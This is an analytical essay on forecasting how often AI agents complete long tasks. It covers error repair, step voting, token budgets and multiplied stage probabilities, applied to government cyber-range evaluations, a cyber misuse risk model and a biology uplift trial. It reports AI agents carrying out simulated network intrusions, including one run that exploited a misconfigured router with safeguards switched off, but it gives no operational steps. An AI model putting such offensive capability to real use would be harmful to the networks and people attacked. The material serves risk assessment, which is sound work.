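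The desktop results include two generations of one model family, both since replaced by newer models. On tasks where all three desktop models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8% of its errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4%. Across all desktop runs, 3.7 Sonnet made 1.9 errors per run and left 1.05 unrepaired, while Sonnet 4.5 made 1.0 and left 0.35. If Sonnet 4.5 had repaired errors only as often as 3.7 Sonnet, it would have left 0.55 per run, so a substantial part of the improvement came from better repair.

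These shares can't be used directly as r in the formula, because it assumes that an unrepaired error ruins the run and that a repaired one does no harm. Neither was true here. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they repaired every error, 18.0% where they repaired only some, and 20.6% where they repaired none. The labels also omit any error that neither the models nor the researchers spotted.

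Duan and colleagues suggest that agents learn from their repairs. After repairing one error, agents repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type in the same run, but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if agents learned nothing, because some types of error are easier to repair and every pair of errors in this comparison began with one that the agent had fixed.

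Smaller models seem to recover less well from mistakes. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a judge model found errors in 79% of Qwen3-8B's runs on one tool-use benchmark and 96% on another, and Qwen3-8B did not consistently detect or repair them.

### Voting on a million small steps

Developers can also build recovery into the software around a model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) does this for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model working alone with an error rate of one in 1,000 moves would almost certainly make a mistake within the first few thousand.

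Each move was a separate task. In each call, the model received the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned one move and the resulting position. The software sampled answers until one had k more votes than any other, then passed the winning position to the next call. It threw away answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, because these were wrong much more often.

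If every wrong vote goes to the same rival answer, the chance that the right answer wins is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At an error rate of one in 1,000, a lead of two votes would give a 35% chance of completing all the moves without a mistake, and a lead of three would give 99.9%. To complete s steps with overall probability t, the system needs a lead of at least

k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p)

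rounded up. This number grows only with the logarithm of s. If p is 99% and t is 95%, a thousand steps require a lead of three votes, a million require four and a billion require six. A less accurate model needs many more votes. At p = 60%, a million steps require a lead of 42.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, with a required lead of three votes, and it completed the puzzle without an error. The first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than they would have been if the votes were fully independent, and one step took 18 rounds of voting before the right move won.

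This puzzle suits the method unusually well. The strategy was in the prompt, so the model only had to carry out the next move. Each position had one correct next move, which made votes easy to compare, and contained everything the next call needed. The researchers also knew the right answer at every step, so they could measure p on a sample before paying for the full run. An agent debugging a program has none of these advantages. It may have several good next moves, which would split the vote, and nobody can list the steps in advance. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution, which they tested, from insight, which they leave mostly to future work.

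### Steps where the majority is wrong

Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. If a model gives the right answer to a step 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, accepting the first answer to lead by three votes lowers its success at that step to 23%. Requiring a lead of ten votes lowers it to 2%.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps like this in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. It starts with n red and n blue checkers at opposite ends of a row, with one empty cell between them, and the player swaps the two groups by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 168 for n = 12. They again put the strategy in the prompt and used a separate call for each move. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. In these errors, it usually chose the right move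 but lost count of a long run of same-coloured checkers when it wrote out the new position.

Pushkin and Abbé call the result a "no-recovery bottleneck". Each call receives only the current position. This protects the model from a long, confusing context, but once the vote selects a wrong position, no later call can detect that a checker is missing. More votes don't help, because they are wrong in the same way.

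Their method, LEAD, keeps single-move calls for easy steps. The software samples several separate answers from the model and accepts the move if they all agree. If they differ, it has the model write out the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before. It discards sequences that contradict the move already made, then chooses the current move by a vote among the rest. Looking ahead can help the model notice that a position leads to a contradiction, and starting one move earlier lets it approach the hard step from an easier position.

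The table shows how often o4-mini solved the puzzle in 50 runs at each size.

| Method | n = 11 | n = 12 | n = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call per move | 14% | 0 | 0 |
| One call per move, with voting | 76% | 16% | 0 |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% |

With LEAD, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle from n = 13 to n = 16 and 80% of those at n = 17. o4-mini's success rate was higher at n = 13 than at n = 12, although the larger puzzle takes 27 more moves, so the number of moves alone doesn't determine success.

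GPT-5.2 got its hardest move at n = 15 right 50% of the time when it started at that move, 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier. An evaluator who started the agent exactly at the hard step would therefore measure 50% success on a step that the agent would nearly always pass when writing out a longer sequence.

LEAD still has to detect the hard steps, and it can do so only when samples disagree. If the model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, 17 samples will all agree on it about one time in six. GPT-5.2's samples agreed on wrong answers so often at n = 17 that the researchers raised the number of samples per move to 70. An average solution then used 43.5 million tokens, about 21 times as many as plain voting.

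### Budgets that stop the agent too soon

Agents use tokens to check their work, undo mistakes and try again, and most evaluations stop them after a fixed number of tokens. The AI Security Institute (AISI) measured success at successively higher limits. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), the best models' 80% horizon on narrow cybersecurity tasks is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

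A low token limit reduces success most on long tasks. For 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks, AISI compared the time a human needs with the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed. The token count rose in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task twice as long needs 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI's rough illustration, with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and billions for a week's work, implies a much steeper rise. Models needed a budget of at least 30 million tokens to complete a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

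Newer models also gained more from a larger token budget. Over the past year, the best models' horizons grew about 60% faster when AISI measured them at 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. This may not hold everywhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that newer models can use more tokens before their performance levels off, but found no consistent trend in how much they gain per token.

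In a technical study, McFadyen and colleagues compared success at the usual token limit with success at a higher one and found uneven gains. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, with ten runs per task.

| Benchmark | Usual limit | Raised limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
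| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The usual limits on the two software benchmarks were already high, so their small gains don't show that budget is unimportant there. AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. But on HealthBench, even a budget hundreds of times larger barely helped. AISI attributes this to weak feedback and finds that extra computing helps most where agents can check their work.

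The review *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) warns against treating such curves as the performance a user would get. They count a run as successful if any submission is right, and they leave out the cost of judge models. Some agents also learn from the grader which submission was right. A forecast therefore depends on whether the real task would give the agent the same feedback, as a program does when it crashes but a research proposal does not.

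One long run can also succeed where many short runs with the same total budget fail. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, found that the number of tokens an agent needs to solve a given task stays within a fairly narrow range. If a task usually takes about 20 million tokens, fifty runs of 1 million each will probably all fail, while a single run of 50 million will probably succeed. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) found a smaller advantage on competitive programming problems. Repeatedly checking and refining one answer reached 49% accuracy, compared with 45% for parallel attempts that used the same number of tokens. The advantage may fade at very large budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave agents up to 100 million tokens and found that they kept improving, but eventually no faster than they would have by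 drawing independent samples.

Testing each step with a small token limit can make the forecast for a long task far too low. For example, a task might have three hard steps, where each try uses half a million tokens and succeeds 10% of the time. An evaluator who limits each step to 1 million tokens allows two tries, measures a 19% success rate per step, and multiplies the three rates to get 0.7% for the whole task. In a complete run with 30 million tokens, the agent has 60 tries to divide among the steps as needed. If it can recognize and undo every failure, it completes the task 95% of the time.

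The forecast can also be too high, as Peng and colleagues warned, if the separate tests together allow more tokens than a complete run does. To avoid both errors, an evaluator first has to let some step tests continue until extra tokens stop helping. She can then record how many tokens each successful run used at each step and calculate how often the totals fit within the budget of a complete run.

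### When a new model recovers better

A new model can repair more of its errors without making fewer of them. Take the two repair rates that Duan and colleagues measured on shared tasks, 43.8% and 64.4%, and suppose that first-try step accuracy stays at 95%. The formula then gives these success rates:

| Length of task | Older repair rate | Newer repair rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 24% | 41% |
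| 200 steps | 0.33% | 2.8% |

On the longer task, the old estimate is too low by a factor of eight. A test that grades only first tries would show no change between the two models. The error is largest on tasks the old model almost never completed, which are the tasks where evaluators most often estimate success from the parts.

The amount of recovery an evaluator misses depends on where she draws the boundaries between steps. If she lets the agent work on each milestone until it passes or runs out of budget, her success rates already include repairs within a milestone. They still exclude cases where the agent discovers at the third milestone that its work on the first was wrong and goes back to fix it. A new model that is better at going back could complete the whole task more often than an older model with the same success rate on each milestone tested separately.

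An evaluator can test for such a change by planting errors, as in the tests of self-conditioning. She gives the old and new models the same harmless errors, such as a wrong column in a table, and a generous budget, then counts how often each model detects the error, fixes it and completes the task. She should plant some errors several steps before their effects appear, because an agent that repairs a failed command at once may still miss a mistake it made an hour earlier.

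Agents may have much room to improve at correcting mistakes. People may have a lower Weibull parameter than agents because they do this better, as Ord suggested. In a July note on measures of ability, METR (2026) likewise assumes that on most tasks today, returns to extra spending flatten sooner for agents than for people, but adds that this could change.

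## Step-by-step estimates in cyber and biological risk assessment

AISI built "The Last Ones" to measure whether an agent can attack a company's computer network from start to finish. It is a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) with about 20 machines and 32 steps between first access and full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Because AISI publishes the average number of steps agents complete and how often they finish all 32, anyone can test the equal-step formula on a realistic threat assessment.

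The first complete runs came in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps over ten runs. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished three of its ten runs. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 finished three of ten. GPT-5.5 had finished two of ten in an earlier test, described in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

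In July, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model its Chinese developer was about to release for anyone to download. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average and finished one run in ten. The leading US models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two best finished six and seven runs out of ten.

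### Testing the equal-step formula

Suppose every step has the same conditional success probability p and a run ends at its first failed step. The agent then completes step k with probability p^k, so the average number of completed steps is

p + p² + ... + p^32 = p × (1 − p^32) / (1 − p)

An average of 16 steps requires a per-step success rate of p = 0.953, which gives an end-to-end success rate of p^32, or 22%. Opus 4.6 completed none of its ten runs. At a true rate of 22%, that would happen 9% of the time, so the lack of completions alone is weak evidence against the formula. The average makes the evidence somewhat stronger. Under the formula, only about 3% of sets of ten runs that average 16 steps contain no completion, because a few complete runs usually help raise the average that high.

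The table repeats the calculation for the other models with a published average.

| Model | Average steps | Implied p | Predicted completion | Recorded completions | Chance of so few |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 95.3% | 22% | 0 of 10 | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 95.8% | 25% | 1 of 10 | 24% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 | 97.6% | 46% | 3 of 10 | 25% |
| Two leading US models (July) | 28.5 | 99.3% | 80% | 13 of 20 | 10% |

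The last row assumes that the average of 28.5 belongs to the two models that finished six and seven runs. All four recorded completion counts are below the prediction, though none is very surprising by itself. In total, the formula predicts about 25 completions in 50 runs, but the models made 17. If the formula were right, 17 or fewer completions would occur less than 1% of the time, so it is probably wrong for this range.

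Differences in difficulty between steps could explain the shortfall. An agent that always passes the first 16 steps and always fails the seventeenth would also average 16 steps without ever finishing the task.

The limit of 100 million tokens per run is another possible explanation. The formula assumes that a run ends because the agent failed a step, but AISI found that models were still making progress when they reached the limit. To tell the two explanations apart, an evaluator would need to know where each run ended and whether the agent was stuck or still making progress.

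The formula can also be used to estimate step accuracy from the completion rate. Finishing 30% of runs implies a p of 0.963, because 0.963^32 is about 0.3, and finishing 60% implies 0.984. The error rate per step would then have fallen from 3.7% to 1.6% between the two versions of Mythos Preview. But these estimates are based on only three and six completions. If both versions had the same true success rate of about 45%, chance would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the implied p is 0.919 to 0.987 for the older version and 0.959 to 0.996 for the newer one.

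### From single skills to whole attacks

Evaluators also test security skills one at a time. In April, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of AISI's expert-level single challenges, but finished only 30% of its runs on the range. Scores on separate skills may not reflect the difficulty of combining them. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they must put them in sequence or fix errors they caused. Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate operational risk. Given the failures it describes, however, multiplying single-task scores would overestimate how often a model completes an attack alone.

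*AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of several simulated networks, likewise found that models struggled with long sequences of actions after gaining access. It also found that results varied widely from run to run, which is a reason not to rely heavily on ten runs.

A failure to finish a range also doesn't show which stages an agent is bad at. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", a second range that leads from an office network to industrial control systems. AISI noted that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at the industrial part, because it had got stuck in the office part. By May, the newer version had finished the range in three of ten runs. AISI could have found out in April whether the industrial part was also an obstacle for the older version by starting it there.

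### A range with no planned steps

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route through it, so there is no list of steps whose success rates could be multiplied. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run was cut short by an infrastructure problem. Twelve successes in twelve runs give a lower limit of about 78% on the true success rate, at 95% confidence.

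AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Multiplying the success probabilities of individual stages would not have been reliable either, because nobody knew in advance which stages a successful attack would have. The models found their own routes by forming and testing hypotheses.

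They also had an easier start than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The chain rule shows what the results leave out:

P(whole attack) = P(getting inside) × P(rest of the attack, given that the agent is inside)

The runs measured something close to the second factor. If an agent got inside in half of its attempts and then always succeeded, it would complete the whole attack half the time. AISI plans to run separate tests for attacks that start from outside and attacks that start from inside.

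OpenAI's safeguards were off in these tests, and no security team was watching the network. "The Last Ones" also has no active defenders, and agents aren't penalized for setting off alerts. Defenders add a chance of failure to every step. Suppose an agent would finish a 32-step attack 60% of the time on an undefended network, and defenders have an independent 5% chance of stopping it at each step. The agent would get past the defenders at all 32 steps 19% of the time (0.95^32), which would lower its overall success rate from 60% to about 12%. The 5% is an invented figure, and neither range measures the real rate.

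### A quantitative model of cyber risk

To estimate harm, an analyst also needs to know how many people would attempt an attack, how often, and how much damage each success would do. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models that combine these quantities. Each describes one kind of attacker, target and attack, from amateurs who deceive employees by email to a state's espionage service. The annual damage in a scenario is

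number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 6.25% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The expected damage is $12.5 million a year. If AI raises the success rate to 13% and the number of attempts by half, the expected damage more than triples to $39 million, although neither change is that large by itself.

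Murray and colleagues estimate an attack's probability of success stage by stage. They take the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 objectives, such as getting in, spreading through the network and causing the final damage. They include a stage only if failing at it would defeat the attack. They sometimes give preparatory stages a success rate of 100% and account for failures there by lowering the number of attempts.

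Some stages can succeed in more than one way. If an attacker can try two methods that work independently 30% and 40% of the time, the stage succeeds with probability

0.3 + 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.58

The chance is at most 40% if there is time for only one method, and 12% if both are necessary. The models allow for all three cases, so they don't count every available method as another step that must succeed.

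### From benchmark scores to stage probabilities

For each scenario, the researchers first estimate every quantity assuming attackers get no significant help from AI, using historical statistics, case studies and an expert's review of each risk model. They then ask how the quantities would change if attackers had an AI model of a given ability.

They measure an AI model's ability by the hardest task it can solve on one of two benchmarks, Cybench or BountyBench. They rank Cybench's tasks by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench consists of 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. For every stage, an expert gets a description of a benchmark task and estimates the success rate of attackers whose AI model can solve that task and all easier ones.

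This step connects tests of AI to the rest of the risk model, and it depends entirely on judgement. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, but the researchers use them even for stages that depend on deception, a limitation they acknowledge. The hardest solved task is also a crude summary of an AI model's ability when the model solves some hard tasks and misses easier ones.

Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one scenario, an extortion attack on a small company. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They then discussed their reasons and estimated again. Each expert had to make 50 estimates per round, covering ten quantities with five benchmark tasks each. For the full set of scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and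 a human expert checked the results for implausible values.

The researchers connect the quantities in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend on it. The arrows run from the benchmark result to the stage probabilities and the other quantities, and from those to the annual damage. Changing the benchmark result therefore changes all of these estimates.

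### Dependence and uncertainty in the model

Murray and colleagues start from the chain rule, then simplify it. They ask experts for the chance of success at each stage given success at the stage before, and multiply:

P(attack succeeds) = product of P(stage i, given stage i − 1 and the benchmark result)

They argue that looking back one stage is enough because a failure at any stage defeats the attack. This is correct if an attacker reaches a stage only after passing all the earlier ones, since success at the previous stage then implies success at every stage before it. But they also say that the stages in the formula need not follow the order of the attack, and when the two orders differ, looking back one stage may not be enough.

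Suppose an attack has three stages and each succeeds half the time. The first and third always succeed or fail together, and the second is independent of both. The true success rate is 1/4. The shortcut estimates each stage given only the success of the one before it. Because the third stage is independent of the second, this gives 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8. Asking experts to assume that all the earlier stages had succeeded would avoid the error without requiring more estimates.

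Making every stage depend on the benchmark result accounts for one shared cause, since a more capable AI model can help at many stages, but not for others, such as a target with poor security throughout. An expert also gives a single probability for all the times an attack uses one kind of stage. That estimate can allow for an attacker reusing a method that worked the first time, but only if the expert thinks of it.

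To represent uncertainty, the researchers turn each expert's range into a probability distribution. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for every quantity and calculates the damage. In each repetition, they take all the values from the same expert.

The order of multiplying and averaging can change the estimate a lot. Suppose one expert gives each of four stages an 80% chance and another gives each 40%. Their estimates for the whole attack are 41% and 2.6%, which average 22%. If the researchers had first averaged the experts at each stage, they would have used 60% four times and obtained 13%. Multiplying each expert's estimates first allows for the possibility that someone who is too pessimistic about one stage is too pessimistic about all of them.

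### What the model produced

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the best AI models available in October 2025 than without AI. It rose significantly again for a hypothetical model that could solve every task on both benchmarks. Success improved most at the stages of breaking in, running the attacker's code and causing the final damage.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and their comparison of human and simulated experts supports this. The two groups' stage probabilities differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The simulated experts' estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were often lower, by up to 70%. In the one scenario that both groups estimated, these differences multiplied together, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage was sometimes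 more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

The human experts' distribution was also so skewed that its average was higher than three quarters of the simulated outcomes. A few very damaging outcomes pull the average up this far, so it gives little idea of a typical year.

There are no real outcomes to check the model's totals against, unlike with a milestone estimate on a range. The October 2025 results predate any model's completion of "The Last Ones". The researchers designed the estimates so they could enter higher benchmark results as models improved, but the two benchmarks can't distinguish between models that solve every task.

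### The multiple-stage fallacy

A forecaster can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. For example, in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gives him about a 2% chance of winning the nomination, and he won it. One such outcome doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but there are general reasons to expect such estimates to be too low.

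People may hesitate to call a stage nearly certain. If ten stages each have a true success rate of 95%, the whole task succeeds 60% of the time. A forecaster who cautiously puts each stage at 80% estimates an 11% chance of completing the task.

Forecasters may also forget that success at earlier stages is evidence about later ones. An attacker who has passed five hard stages is probably more skilled than average, or has a badly defended target, so forecasters should give the sixth stage a higher probability than they would give it by itself. A list of stages can also leave out other routes to the same end. These last two problems can also affect rates measured in separate tests, whereas the first applies to judged probabilities.

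Multiplication doesn't always make estimates too low. Experts can be overconfident at every stage, and people often overestimate the chance that a whole series of events will happen when they judge it in one go. The equal-step formula's estimates for "The Last Ones" were too high.

Murray and colleagues' model is partly protected against the fallacy because it leaves out stages that could not stop an attack, gives some others a 100% chance of success and allows for alternative methods within a stage. Part of the bias may also cancel when the researchers compare damage with and without AI. If an expert's estimates are too low by the same proportion in both cases, the ratio between them is still correct, although the estimated damage in dollars is too low.

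The main reply to this objection is that explicit stages show where people disagree. Suppose two experts both give an attack a 1% chance of success, one because she thinks breaking in is nearly impossible and the other because he expects defenders to stop the attack at the end. Their totals alone would not reveal this disagreement. If AISI then shows that agents can break in reliably, the first expert should raise her estimate a lot and the second should barely change his.

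Murray and colleagues make this case for publishing their numbers, and their study gives an example. The nine experts differed far more about numbers of attackers and amounts of damage than about the chances of success at each stage. Better tests of AI models on the stages would therefore not settle their largest disagreements. (The comparison is not quite fair, as the researchers point out, because a probability cannot exceed 1 and the other quantities have no such limit.)

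But exposing disagreements doesn't remove a bias that all the experts share. To check for such a bias, a researcher could ask some experts about an attack divided into four stages and others about the same attack divided into eight. If the overall probabilities were consistently lower with eight stages, the number of stages would be affecting the estimates. She could also ask a third group for the chance that the whole attack succeeds, without mentioning stages, although that estimate could have different errors.

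### Open problems in risk modelling

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which Murray co-wrote, draws on a workshop with 22 experts. It lists unresolved questions of this kind, including how finely to divide a risk and how to tell whether a model is any good.

Jackson and colleagues trace the approach to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety, the first large-scale use of event trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a loss of coolant, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of the outcome at its end. Engineers can do this for a reactor because they know its parts and can mostly list the ways it might fail. They argue that the method fits AI systems poorly because the ways an AI system might fail are so hard to list. The builders of Zero Energy,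 for example, did not know which routes the models would find.

The paper also criticizes simpler models of cyber risk that treat stages as independent or only weakly related. A Bayesian network can make a later stage depend on earlier ones, but someone has to estimate the probabilities. If there are ten stages that each succeed or fail, and each may depend on all the earlier ones, the network needs 1,023 probabilities. If each stage depends only on the one before it, the network needs 19. An analyst who wants only the chance that all ten stages succeed needs ten probabilities, but can't use them to work out, for example, what would happen if an attacker failed at one stage and found another way around it.

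Even ten numbers are of little use if the experts are poorly calibrated, for example if events they call 20% likely happen far more or less often than 20% of the time. Jackson and colleagues say that getting well-calibrated estimates is a further difficulty for Bayesian networks. Regulators already depend on such methods. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act calls for developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the term, and Jackson and colleagues say there is no consensus on what qualifies.

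### A laboratory trial with novices

In biology, researchers have measured how much AI helps people at each stage instead of asking experts to guess. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

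The researchers also pooled the results of the individual tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, so the trial doesn't establish that AI helped, but the effect could also be large.

If AI multiplied the conditional success probability by 1.4 at each of three tasks in a row, it would multiply the completion rate by 1.4³, or about 2.7. That would raise the rate from 6.6% to 18%, or about 14 of the novices with AI, but only four finished.

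The 6.6% comes from only five people, so the trial neither confirms nor rules out the multiplied uplift. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval of 0.22 to 2.8, which just includes the predicted 2.7. The prediction is also very uncertain, since cubing the ends of the interval for a single task gives a range of 0.41 to 18. The result gives some reason to doubt an increase of 2.7 times and stronger reason to doubt a much larger one.

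Multiplying could also be wrong even if the figure of 1.4 were exact. Suppose that 6% of novices are skilled enough to complete all three tasks with or without AI. The others pass each task 20% of the time without AI and 30.5% of the time with it. Across all novices, the success rate on a single task rises from 24.8% to 34.7%, which is 1.4 times as high. The completion rate rises only from 6.8% to 8.7%, or 1.3 times, because most who finish would have finished anyway. The uplifts to multiply are those among people who have passed the earlier tasks, and the average uplift across all novices can be much higher.

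A trial would need about 125 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 18%, and about 3,000 in each group for the rise from 6.8% to 8.7%. Researchers can more easily measure each task's pass rate among novices who passed the earlier tasks, with and without AI, although few novices reach the last task. No one appears to have published a similar laboratory trial with models from 2026.
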